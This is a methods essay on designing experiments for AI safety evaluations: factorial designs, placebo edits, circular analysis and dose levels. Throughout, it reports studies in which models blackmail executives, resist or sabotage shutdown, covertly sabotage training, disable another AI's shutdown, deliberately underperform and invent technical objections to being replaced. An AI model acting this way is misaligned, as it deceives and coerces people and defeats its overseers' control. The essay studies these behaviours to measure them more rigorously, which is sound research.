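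### Factorial designs and their fractions

A full factorial design tests every combination of edits, which requires eight versions for three edits, 32 for five, and 4,096 for twelve. It can estimate every main effect and every interaction, including those among three or more edits.

For a small number of edits, a full factorial design also uses runs more efficiently than testing one edit at a time. With three edits and 80 runs, testing one at a time uses four versions with 20 runs each, so each effect is estimated by comparing 20 runs with 20. The full factorial uses eight versions with 10 runs each, and each edit is present in 40 runs and absent in the other 40. Each main effect is therefore estimated by comparing 40 runs with 40, which halves the variance of the estimate.

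A fractional factorial design runs a selected part of the combinations. Write +1 when an edit is present and −1 when it is absent. A half-fraction for edits A, B and C keeps the four versions in which the product of the three codes is +1:

| Version | A | B | C | A × B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 78 |
| B alone | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 78 |
| C alone | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 80 |
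| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 70 |

The scores come from the first example, with A and B interacting, plus an edit C that has no effect at all. To estimate the effect of C, the experimenter subtracts the average without C from the average with it:

(80 + 70) / 2 − (78 + 78) / 2 = −3

C appears to lower the score by 3 points. The columns for C and A × B are identical, so these four versions can't separate the main effect of C from the interaction between A and B. Statisticians call the two effects confounded. The estimate for C includes half of the A × B interaction of −6. Likewise, the main effect of A is confounded with the interaction between B and C, and that of B with the interaction between A and C. Since C does nothing, those two interactions are zero, and the design correctly gives −5 for both A and B.

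More runs of the same four versions would only make the false estimate for C more precise. The experimenter has to run the other half of the design, which consists of the original prompt and the three versions with two edits. Their scores are 80 with no edits, 70 with A and B, and 78 with each of the other pairs, so the estimate for C becomes

(78 + 78) / 2 − (80 + 70) / 2 = +3

The two halves average to the correct answer of zero.

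Fractions of larger designs are safer. For five edits, the 16 versions whose codes multiply to +1 confound each main effect only with the interaction among the other four edits, and each two-edit interaction only with the interaction among the other three. Interactions among three or more edits are often small, but they may not be in a prompt where five instructions all affect the same behaviour.

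Experimenters can also switch each edit on or off at random, independently for every run, and estimate the effects with a regression. This works with any number of edits and any budget, and over many runs, unlike the half-fraction, it doesn't confound a main effect with a particular interaction. But the main effects depend on how often each edit appears. In the example with A and B, if B is present in 90% of runs, the average effect of A is 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × (−2) = −7.4. If B is present in 10% of runs, the average is −2.6.

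| Procedure | Versions for k edits | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time | k + 1 | Effect of each edit on the original prompt | Misses harm that needs a combination |
| Remove one at a time | k + 1 | Effect of each edit within the full bundle | Misses redundant edits |
| Full factorial | 2^k | All main effects and interactions | Number of versions doubles with each edit |
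| Half-fraction | 2^k / 2 | Main effects, if the confounded interactions are negligible | Can credit an interaction to the wrong edit |
| Random combinations | As many as the budget allows | Effects averaged over the combinations drawn | Few runs for combinations of rare settings |

### Two motives for blackmail

A 2025 study by Anthropic used a two-by-two design to find out what drives models to act against the company deploying them. One scenario was much like the blackmail test described earlier, with each of 16 models playing an email agent that discovers an executive's affair. The experimenters varied whether the agent was about to be replaced and whether its goals conflicted with the company's new direction. They ran each model 100 times per condition in the main comparisons. Five of the models show how differently the two factors could combine:

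| Model | Blackmail with neither | With threat only | With threat and goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 66% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 25% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The threat alone had nearly the full effect on Claude Opus 4, but it had no visible effect on GPT-4.1 until the experimenters added the goal conflict. Calculating the interaction requires a fourth number, the blackmail rate with a goal conflict and no threat. The charts in Anthropic's post show that condition for a different behaviour, leaking military blueprints to a competitor.

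The size of the interaction for GPT-4.1 depends on the missing number, its blackmail rate with a goal conflict alone. If that rate was also 80%, the threat had no effect and there was no interaction. If it was zero, GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when both factors were present, and the interaction was 80 percentage points. We can't infer the rate from the leaking scenario, where GPT-4.1 leaked documents in 99% of runs with a goal conflict alone, because a model may leak more readily than it blackmails.

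Anthropic's own conclusion needs less evidence. It claims that a threat or a goal conflict can each be sufficient for harmful behaviour. A threat alone led to blackmail in most models, a goal conflict alone led to leaks in all 16, and the controls with neither factor produced no blackmail and a single leak. (The scenarios themselves came from repeated rewriting to make two Claude models misbehave, which raises a problem of circular analysis that the next section takes up.)

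Each of the two factors combined more than one edit. In the conditions with a goal conflict, the system prompt usually gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and emails showed the company turning away from it. The conditions without a conflict removed both. The threat also differed, because the replacement model had opposite goals in the conditions with a conflict and the same goals in those without one. In the conditions without a threat, emails explicitly said that the model would not be replaced, so the experiment compared a threat with a reassurance.

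Anthropic also tested a remedy that added three prohibitions to the system prompt together, against endangering people, using personal affairs as leverage and disclosing confidential information. When Claude Opus 4 faced both a threat and a goal conflict, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaking from 96% to 75%. Because the prohibitions were added together, the comparison can't show whether the one on using affairs reduced blackmail and the one on disclosure reduced leaks, or whether either one reduced both.

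### Rewriting the whole scenario

A forum commenter found Anthropic's scenario too contrived, so they took the version with a threat and no goal conflict and wrote three variants that were more realistic. In the new story, a company switches one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competing model. The commenter also removed the rushed timetable and made the employees more professional. Claude kept guessing that the woman in the affair was related to the chief executive, so the commenter changed her surname. One variant left out the affair.

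Claude Opus 4 ran ten times on each of the three variants. It attempted blackmail in one of the 30 runs, but accepted the switch without trying to subvert it in only about half of them. In other runs, it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons why the change was unsafe. The model could therefore act to protect itself outside Anthropic's original story. But because the timetable, the characters and the nature of the replacement had all changed, these results can't explain why blackmail was so much rarer than in Anthropic's experiment, where the rate was 86%.

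The commenter then removed only the system prompt passage that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. This single change was more informative about causes. One of the variants then produced no self-preserving reasoning in ten runs. If half of the runs would otherwise have contained such reasoning, the chance of seeing none in ten would be about one in a thousand.

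Removing the same passage from Anthropic's original scenario still left some blackmail. The passage might matter only in the milder story, which would be an interaction. The results might also differ because the commenter looked for self-preserving reasoning in one scenario and blackmail in the other. A test for an interaction would run both scenarios with and without the passage and score all four sets of answers the same way.

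### Twelve factors varied independently

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of many more influences by drawing combinations of them at random. They built 11 test environments where a model has an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", their term for an action that violates norms or human intentions. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the model.

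They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic factors, such as a threat of replacement or human review of the model's actions, which should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant content and instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had changed the goal given to the model and the conflict with the company's goals together, but here they were separate factors.

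Some factors had up to eight values, so an environment with all 12 has about 7.4 million possible combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples in total, across 23 models and 11 environments. That is far too few to test every combination, but enough to estimate average effects with the model

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline and c₁(F₁) is the amount the first factor's current value adds to the log-odds. When the researchers pooled several models and environments, they gave each model-environment pair its own baseline but assumed that the factors had the same effects in every pair.

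UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports that giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Under the additive model, a behaviour that starts at 5% would rise to 7.3% with one of these changes and 10.6% with both. Instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions to act independently or to consult humans, also had large effects.

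Strategic factors accounted for about half of what the 12 factors explained, with most models between 30% and 70%. The researchers measured the improvement from adding the strategic factors in two ways, first on their own and then after the other six factors. The two results can differ, just as adding and removing a prompt line can have different effects, so the researchers averaged them.

The study found no clear trend in this share as models became more capable. It found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflict, although models varied a lot.

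### What an additive model can hide

The formula has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a threat multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not there is a goal conflict. In one exploratory check, reported in an appendix, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether action efficacy, meaning whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its aim, mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody reviewed its actions, or under particular instructions about reasoning. They found nothing significant and didn't investigate further.

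That check covered three of the 66 possible pairs of factors, all involving a factor whose own effect was small. It didn't cover a threat combined with a goal conflict, the pair in Anthropic's experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues say they stopped there because estimates of interactions are less certain, many interactions would probably average out across models and environments, and interactions are likely to be smaller than main effects. Those are good reasons to put main effects first in a broad survey. But an interaction that averages out can still be large in one environment, which matters to someone deploying a model there.

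The sampling also made some interactions harder to estimate. The researchers drew some settings more often than others to see more unsanctioned behaviour. The model had a goal in 89% of samples and there was a goal conflict in 75%, so only 2.75% had neither. If the noise is the same in all four combinations of these two factors, estimating their interaction takes about 3.4 times as many samples as it would if the combinations were equally common.

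The effects of the factors also varied across the study's models and environments. More irrelevant content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's and had almost no effect in Google's. The effect of goal conflict depended heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which could be a sensible response to a tense situation.

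When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this environment and three others in which the behaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller in the more capable half of the models. The evidence that capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict is therefore weaker than it appears from the pooled estimates.

They also measured how well the additive formula fitted. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran each of a random set of combinations 30 times to get its rate without assuming any formula. They compared their formula with the best possible prediction from the factors. Even with details specific to each environment added, the formula captured only about half of what could be predicted, on average. Interactions could account for part of the rest, but so could random choices that the formula left out. The estimates of this share were rough enough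 that one exceeded 100%.

A smaller follow-up could test for particular interactions directly. Including or omitting each of three factors (a goal, a goal conflict and a threat of replacement) gives eight combinations, so 400 runs of each would total 3,200 for one model in one environment. If the behaviour occurred about half the time, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points for each main effect and 3.5 for each interaction between two factors. This design would reliably detect an interaction of 10 points with about half a percent of the runs in the original study.

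Even a full set of interactions wouldn't let us rank the 12 factors by how much they matter to a model, because the factors had no common dose scale and the researchers implemented some much more forcefully than others. Goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs of messages and documents, whereas action efficacy could depend on a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the recipient of an email later that day anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect of action efficacy as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the models' behaviour, but they acknowledge that the cue was subtler and that they don't know whether the models understood it as intended.

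Another problem is that the overall importance scores add up the effects of all of a factor's values. The date, with eight values, naturally gets a higher score than a factor with two, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare models rather than factors. UK AISI points out that a different selection of factors might also have changed the even split between strategic and other factors. Wording the same 12 factors differently might have changed it too, for example by spending several paragraphs on whether the action would work and hinting at a goal conflict in a single calendar entry.

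## Checking that the edit changed only what was intended

Deleting one sentence from a prompt changes several things. The prompt gets shorter, and the text after the deleted sentence moves earlier. The tone may become less pushy, and a test scenario may look more or less like a real workplace. The model may also reach different conclusions about facts the prompt leaves out, such as who the user is or whether anyone will read the answer. Any of these changes could affect the outcome. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates the causes of model misbehaviour, calls careful changes to the prompt or environment by far the most effective way to test an explanation, but warns that it can be hard to know what they alter.

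### Information equivalence

Political scientists have the same problem with survey experiments, in which respondents read randomly assigned versions of a story. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of testing whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Readers told that a country is a democracy are more likely to assume it is rich, European and allied with the United States. Those assumptions could reduce support for an attack even if democracy itself made no difference.

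Two versions are information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about the background of the story. If Z is the version and Bᵢ(Z) stands for respondent i's background beliefs, the condition is

Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every i

Random assignment can't guarantee this, because the text itself causes the difference in beliefs.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons and then answered questions about ten background facts, such as its main religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. These questions are placebo tests, because the answers should be the same whichever version a person read. In the basic version of the story, all ten differed. The researchers tried three remedies:

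- Asking respondents to think about the situation in general terms had no visible benefit.
- Stating some of the background, such as alliances and trade, reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones, but not on religion or race.
- Giving the country's type of government an accidental cause worked best. In this story an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either dies, after which the army takes over, or survives.

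In all the designs, people were less willing to attack a democracy. The basic story had a confound, but the confound hadn't created the effect.

Suppose an experimenter adds "A human reviews every email you send" to an agent's instructions and counts how often the agent breaks a rule. The sentence may also make the scenario look more like a test. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 10% of runs when it treats the scenario as a test and 30% when it treats it as real, whether or not anyone reviews its emails. If the added sentence raises the share of runs treated as a test from 20% to 60%, rule-breaking falls from 26% to 18%. The experimenter could wrongly attribute this 8-point drop to human review.

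The experimenter can check for this by asking the model, in separate runs, how likely it is that the scenario is a test, how strict the company is, and whether the emails are sensitive. If the answers differ between the two prompts, the edit may have changed more than intended, although this doesn't prove that the same inferences affect the agent's actions.

Here too, the prompts could attribute the difference to chance. Both should state the chance of selection, for example by explaining that software randomly picks half of all mailboxes for human review. One prompt would then say that this mailbox was picked, and the other that it wasn't. Dafoe and colleagues tried a similar lottery for childcare places, and some differences in background beliefs remained, perhaps because winners assumed that the company had more places to give away. Comparing the new prompts also measures only the effect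 of review at a company that already reviews some mailboxes.

A team doesn't need these checks if it only wants to know whether to ship the sentence, because the model's inferences are then part of the effect the team cares about.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit is a neutral change of similar length and position, which measures the effect of editing as such. There are two useful kinds, and they answer different questions:

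| Version | Target sentence | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Present | Full |
| Deletion | Absent | Shorter |
| Neutral replacement | Absent | Full |
| Neutral edit elsewhere | Present | Full |

Comparing the deletion with the neutral replacement shows the effect of length. Comparing the original with the neutral replacement shows the effect of the target sentence's content, as long as the replacement is neutral. Only an edit to irrelevant text elsewhere shows whether the outcome changes even when the target sentence stays the same.

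A 2026 investigation of Anthropic's blackmail scenario illustrates the difference. It used Prism, software in which AI agents plan, run and analyse experiments on safety tests. GPT-4.1 played the email agent. The system prompt encouraged the agent to use its full capacity and included the statement that "working independently from your user is a strength". If that statement causes the agent to blackmail, the test partly measures obedience to an instruction.

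Prism deleted the sentence in one version and replaced it in another with one of similar length about who maintains the agent's workspace. It ran each version 40 times. A separate AI agent, which knew neither the hypothesis nor which version was which, built classifiers to judge the emails.

| Responses out of 40 | Original | Neutral replacement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the affair as leverage | 34 | 36 | 35 |
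| Openly threatened the executive | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| Put pressure on him through someone else | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| Counted as blackmail by the test's own scorer | 29 | 22 | 23 |

Deleting the sentence had almost no measured effect on whether the model used the affair. The 95% interval for the change runs from −13 to +18 points, so a moderate effect remains possible. The user's message also still told the agent not to wait for confirmation, which means much the same as the deleted sentence. As with the redundant edits described earlier, that remaining instruction could have kept the model using the affair at a similar rate.

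The form of the blackmail may have changed. Prism planned to treat such a change as a side effect of editing if it also appeared under the placebo. That reasoning is wrong here because the placebo, a neutral replacement, also removes the target sentence. If the sentence encourages open threats, they should become rarer in both edited versions, and they did. Together, those versions had 9 open threats in 80 runs, compared with 12 in 40 for the original (p ≈ 0.01). But this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and none of the 12 comparisons in Prism's analysis was significant after correction. A neutral edit elsewhere in the prompt would have helped to distinguish the effect of removing the sentence from a side effect of editing.

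### When the scorer misses a change in form

Larger experiments later in the investigation showed a clearer change in form. One removed three cues together: the sentence about independence, the instruction not to wait for confirmation, and the passage about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Another told the model that reviewers would read its scratchpad, a space for reasoning that the original prompt describes as private.

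| | Original | Three cues removed | Original | Monitored scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Used the affair as leverage | 96% | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Aimed it at the executive directly | 74% | 26% | 81% | 55% |
| Counted as blackmail by the test's own scorer | 78% | 26% | 85% | 60% |

With the cues removed, the model still used the affair in 90% of runs, but it mostly stopped writing to the executive and instead urged sympathetic colleagues to put pressure on him. The test's scorer recorded a two-thirds drop in blackmail because it counts a response only if it includes an email to the executive, contains the word "blackmail" or "leverage", and passes a grading model's check. In the three-version experiment, the scorer flagged all 72 responses that put direct pressure on the executive and none of the 39 that worked only through other people.

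Prism's final report concludes that the edits changed how the model blackmails but not whether it does. The evidence for a change in form is strong, but the claim that the rate didn't change is weaker, because the 95% intervals for the change in rate run from about −16 to +4 points for removing the cues and −17 to +2 for the monitored scratchpad. Neither experiment included a placebo edit. The three deletions also shortened the prompt by more than 300 characters, and because Prism made them together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

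### Circular analysis

Circular analysis means using the same results to choose what to study and to measure it. Suppose an experimenter writes 50 versions of a scenario, runs each ten times, and keeps the one with the most blackmail. Every version has a true blackmail rate of 20%, but by chance the selected version will show blackmail in about five of its ten runs on average. The experimenter then removes the threat of replacement from that version, runs it again, and gets about 20%. The edit appears to have lowered the rate by 30 points, but the rate would have fallen just as far without it. This is regression to the mean, which happens because an extreme result usually comes partly from luck that doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

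Rerunning the original version alongside the edited one removes this error. Prism found a related false effect with Claude Opus 4.6, which argued against its shutdown without blackmailing anyone. Deleting the passage about pursuing its goals seemed to reduce this resistance from 88% to 55%. When Prism repeated both versions with more runs and a more reliable classifier, the rates were 78% and 75%.

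Fresh runs don't help if the scenario's high rate is real but depends on details that happen to suit one model. Suppose the tuned version has a true rate of 60%, while typical versions of the same story have 20%. Its names, phrasing and order of emails account for the other 40 points, and changing any of them tends to lose some of that advantage. If a neutral edit keeps three quarters of it on average, the rate becomes

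20% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

Without a placebo edit, the experimenter would attribute the 10-point drop to the feature the edit removed. A similar effect may partly explain why blackmail nearly disappeared when the forum commenter rewrote Anthropic's scenario, since Anthropic had arrived at the original by repeated rewriting.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a low rate for a model may only mean that their search didn't find the version of a scenario most likely to make it misbehave. In one scenario, which they developed mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent at an AI company can secretly interfere with a training run it has objected to. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the training in 11 runs, and the other models did so once in 220 runs combined.

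To avoid fitting the scenario to one set of details, the experimenter can tune it across many configurations at once. They list the details that shouldn't matter, such as names, company, email order and incidental wording, vary them at random, and judge each revision by its average result across these configurations. For the final measurement, they draw new configurations and run each one with and without the feature under test. This gives the feature's average effect over a stated set of scenarios. It can't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, which, as UK AISI points out, remains unclear whenever researchers find a behaviour by searching for it.

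### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been told to allow a shutdown. This could be evidence that models try to preserve themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The user asks the model to solve the problems and also to let the shutdown go ahead, without making clear which matters more. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

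| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Anything except immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, including attempts to save or submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. In 89% of the failures that occurred despite the advance instruction, the model's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs.

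Before Google DeepMind published these results, Palisade had responded to similar criticism from others by testing its own "unambiguous" instructions, which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance fell in most models but didn't disappear, and in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that training has taught some models to prioritize completing tasks over following instructions carefully.

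Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than the prompts it had written itself. This may be because Google DeepMind's edit changed two things. It set the priority, and it also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because in some runs the model had tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the improvement may have come from explaining how to comply.

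Different edits can help to separate the explanations:

| Edit | If priorities are unclear | If finishing the task outweighs instructions | If the model avoids shutdown for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown has priority | Resistance disappears | Some may remain | Some may remain |
| Move shutdown to after the task | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears | Resistance remains |
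| Add that the model will be wiped, with priorities still unclear | No clear change | No clear change | Resistance rises |
| Replace shutdown with a harmless interruption | Resistance remains | Resistance remains | Resistance disappears |

Google DeepMind's most informative edit was moving the shutdown to after the task. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs of that version, so the 95% upper limit on its true rate of resistance there is about 0.3%. Clarifying the priority is less informative, because a model with a mild tendency to avoid shutdown might still obey a clear order. The threat of a wipe had the same weakness, since it was added only to instructions that already produced 100% compliance. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have left room for an effect.

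One commenter objected that the maths problems give the model a reason to avoid shutdown, and that this is the reasoning that worries safety researchers, because nearly any goal is harder to achieve after being switched off. The edits can't address that objection because they test whether the model avoids shutdown for its own sake, and a model that avoids shutdown only to finish its work could still be dangerous.

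Nobody in this exchange reported results for the harmless interruption. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar control, which tells a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between them, it has the same difficulty with conflicting instructions as in the shutdown test, though nobody would consider its behavior a threat to humanity.

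Missing controls are a large part of their criticism of research on AI scheming, which they compare with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that many studies only show that models sometimes fall short of perfect behaviour, which random variation or a mistake could explain. Other studies have a control that doesn't rule out a mundane explanation. For instance, one compared models told to give wrong answers with models told to give right ones, and the difference may only show that models follow instructions. *Model Incrimination* likewise names confusion as a benign cause of worrying actions, and *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* lists conflicting directives among the easily overlooked confounders.

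Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no self-preserving sabotage once prompts no longer stressed the importance of the model's goal. Song, a researcher who worked on a different set of tests, told Fortune that her team's prompts had never contained such language. In 99.7% of trials in those tests, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another AI model with which it had a good history. Emphasis on the goal therefore can't explain that result, although some other feature of the scenario might.

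### Confounds that grow with the dose

A smooth response curve can look like strong evidence that the intended feature is responsible. But if a confound grows with the dose, its effect can produce the same smooth curve. Suppose an experimenter repeats an instruction up to eight times and measures accuracy, then does the same with neutral filler of equal length:

| Copies | Accuracy with the instruction | Accuracy with filler | Difference |
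|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 77% | −1 |
| 4 | 72% | 74% | −2 |
| 8 | 64% | 68% | −4 |

Accuracy falls steadily with the number of copies, by 16 points in total, but 12 of those points come from the longer prompt. With a placebo only at eight copies, the experimenter could measure the 12-point drop but not tell whether it builds up gradually or appears suddenly after four copies. The experimenter therefore needs a placebo at every level above zero. Subtracting the filler's effect also assumes that extra length lowers accuracy equally whether the text is filler or instruction.

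With steering and partial ablation, the confound is often general damage to the model. Suppose a steering vector meant to discourage cheating lowers the cheating rate from 40% to 30%, 20% and 10% as the coefficient rises. If success on ordinary programming tasks falls from 90% to 70%, 45% and 20% at the same coefficients, the model may cheat less because it has become worse at programming. Measuring success on ordinary tasks at every coefficient would expose the problem, as would steering with the random directions of equal length described earlier.

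A gradient may also fit two explanations even if nothing else varies. When o3 deliberately underperformed on a test, it did so less as instructions against underperforming became more explicit. This would happen if o3 had misunderstood what the user wanted, but also if it was underperforming to secure its own deployment and gave more weight to clearer orders. Two other edits stopped the underperformance without forbidding it, which is better evidence for a misunderstanding than the gradient is.

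### A checklist for prompt and component edits

1. Write down the one feature that the edit should change, then list what else it could change, including length, position, tone, realism and likely inferences about the background.
2. Check that the text replacement actually took place. Python's replace function returns the original text without an error if the search phrase doesn't match, perhaps because someone typed a long dash instead of a hyphen. The two versions are then identical, and the experiment will probably find no effect. Have the code stop if the text hasn't changed, and save a comparison of the exact prompts that reached the model.
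3. Search the rest of the prompt, including the user's message, for other cues with the same meaning.
4. Run a neutral replacement and a neutral edit elsewhere, preferably in several wordings, because any one "neutral" sentence may have an effect of its own.
5. Ask placebo questions about the background in separate runs.
6. Collect fresh runs of the original at the same time as the edited versions, and leave out the runs that led to the choice of scenario.
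7. If tuning shaped the scenario, measure the effect on newly drawn configurations.
8. Read some of the responses that the scorer passed as harmless, and add a measure that catches indirect forms of the behaviour.
9. Include a placebo edit or an off-target measure at every dose, and plot it beside the main curve.

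## Choosing levels, wordings and sample sizes

Anthropic removed the line that held Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls, but its post doesn't say whether 50 or 100 words would have hurt the model's programming too. An experimenter could find out by changing the number in the instruction and measuring the share of programming tasks the model completes. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the question and the quantity that would answer it.
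2. Run a small pilot to find the range of doses over which the outcome changes.
3. Place the levels within that range.
4. Choose the wordings and the test items.
5. Set the sample sizes.
6. Register the analysis, which means putting a dated copy of the plan on record.
7. Collect fresh data.

### The question and the pilot

An experimenter can answer "Does a word limit hurt programming?" by comparing a very loose limit with a tight one. Answering "How tight can the limit be before programming suffers?" requires estimating a dose, such as the limit at which the success rate has dropped by 5 points. The experimenter should write down the quantity to be estimated, its unit and the precision needed, for example "to within a factor of two".

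The pilot covers a wide range with few levels. Limits of 5, 25, 125 and 625 words, with 40 tasks each, would show roughly where success starts to fall, where it stops falling, and whether the output is still usable at the tightest limit. At a success rate of 70%, the average for each limit has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the pilot can locate the steep part of the curve but can't determine the curve's shape. It should include several wordings, because the sample-size calculation needs an estimate of how much results differ between them.

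### Placing the levels

| Question | Where the levels go |
|---|---|
| Is there an effect? | The two ends of the usable range |
| Where is the midpoint? | Several around the suspected midpoint, and one on each plateau |
| Is there a peak, and where? | Many closely spaced levels inside the range |
| Where does a rate cross a limit, such as 5%? | Several on both sides of the suspected crossing |

If the curve is a straight line and the noise is constant, the best design puts half of the runs at each end of the dose range (Atkinson and Woods, 2015, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*). Estimating the midpoint, where the effect is half of its maximum, requires levels on the plateaus as well as near the middle, because the maximal effect has to be known first. Detecting a peak requires levels closer together than the peak is wide.

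Toxicologists often use what *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) calls a uniform design, with equally spaced doses and the same number of subjects at each. For a dose that ranges over a factor of ten or more, geometric spacing, which multiplies the dose by a constant at each step, usually works better. Six levels from 25 to 800 words could be:

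- Equal spacing: 25, 180, 335, 490, 645, 800
- Geometric spacing: 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800

If the midpoint is at 60 words, the equally spaced levels narrow it to between 25 and 180 words, and the geometric ones to between 50 and 100. Geometric steps never reach zero, so the zero dose has to be added as an extra level. Equal spacing suits a blending weight that runs from 0 to 1. Once a pilot has narrowed the range to a factor of two, the choice hardly matters, since equal spacing gives 50, 75 and 100 words and geometric spacing gives 50, 71 and 100.

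The steepness of the curve determines how far apart the dose levels can be. On a Hill curve, the dose has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/h) to take the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum. With h = 2 that is a factor of 9, so doubling the dose at each step puts about three levels on the steep part. With h = 4 it is a factor of 3, and doubling puts only one or two levels there.

### Optimal designs

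Statisticians have worked out which doses give the most precise curve for a given number of runs. The most widely used criterion, D-optimality, makes the joint confidence region for the curve's parameters as small as possible. When the outcome is yes-or-no and its log-odds follow a straight line, the curve has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Atkinson and Woods show that the D-optimal design for this curve uses only two doses, with half of the runs where the rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%.

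These rates are a compromise. An answer tells us most about the log-odds when the rate p is near 50%, because near 0% or 100% almost all answers are the same. The information is proportional to p(1 − p). But two doses close to the midpoint are also close to each other, which makes the slope imprecise. For doses at log-odds of −x and +x, the best design maximises the product p(1 − p)·x:

| Rates at the two doses | x | p(1 − p)·x | Runs needed, relative to the best design |
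|---|---|---|---|
| 32% and 68% | 0.77 | 0.167 | 1.3 |
| 18% and 82% | 1.54 | 0.224 | 1 |
| 4% and 96% | 3.09 | 0.129 | 1.7 |
| 0.2% and 99.8% | 6.17 | 0.013 | 17 |

Spacing doses at twice the ideal distance wastes more runs than spacing them at half the ideal distance. An experimenter who believes the curve is four times shallower than it is ends up with the design in the last row and learns almost nothing. As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods recommend doses that give rates between 15% and 85%.

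The most efficient design has only as many doses as the formula has parameters, so it can't reveal that the formula is wrong. Atkinson and Woods describe data from 1935 in which groups of about 60 beetles each received one of eight doses of an insecticide. Later statisticians used those data to argue that a lopsided curve fits better than the symmetrical logistic curve. Both curves would have fitted data from only two doses equally well.

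An experimenter can guard against this mistake by spreading the runs equally over five doses with expected rates of 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. If the logistic curve is right, this takes only about 15% more runs than the two-dose design for the same precision, and the three extra doses can show whether it is right. The calculation is harder for curves with unknown plateaus, but the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) has an online tool, *Optimal Experimental Design for single substance and interaction trials*, that computes D-optimal doses for the Hill curve (under the name log-logistic) and for one alternative.

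An optimal design also depends on a guess about the curve, which can change between experiments. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (Cui, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on sea urchin embryos. In the summer of 2022, Collins chose the doses from experience, mostly in roughly geometric ladders such as 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 3,000 and 10,000. The midpoint, the dose at which half of the embryos developed abnormally, was about 12. The team calculated optimal doses from these results and used them in December, when the lowest nonzero dose was about 9. By then the midpoint had fallen to about 1.2, and the fitted curve matched the data poorly. Cui and colleagues suspect a genetic shift in the animals.

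They later compared four designs at equal sample size. Collins's ladders gave the best estimate of the whole curve under all four sets of parameters they tried. Designs aimed partly at the midpoint located it better, so the theory helped with that narrower question. A language model update between the pilot and the main experiment could move the midpoint, as the season did. That is a reason to use the same model version for both and to keep a few levels outside the expected range.

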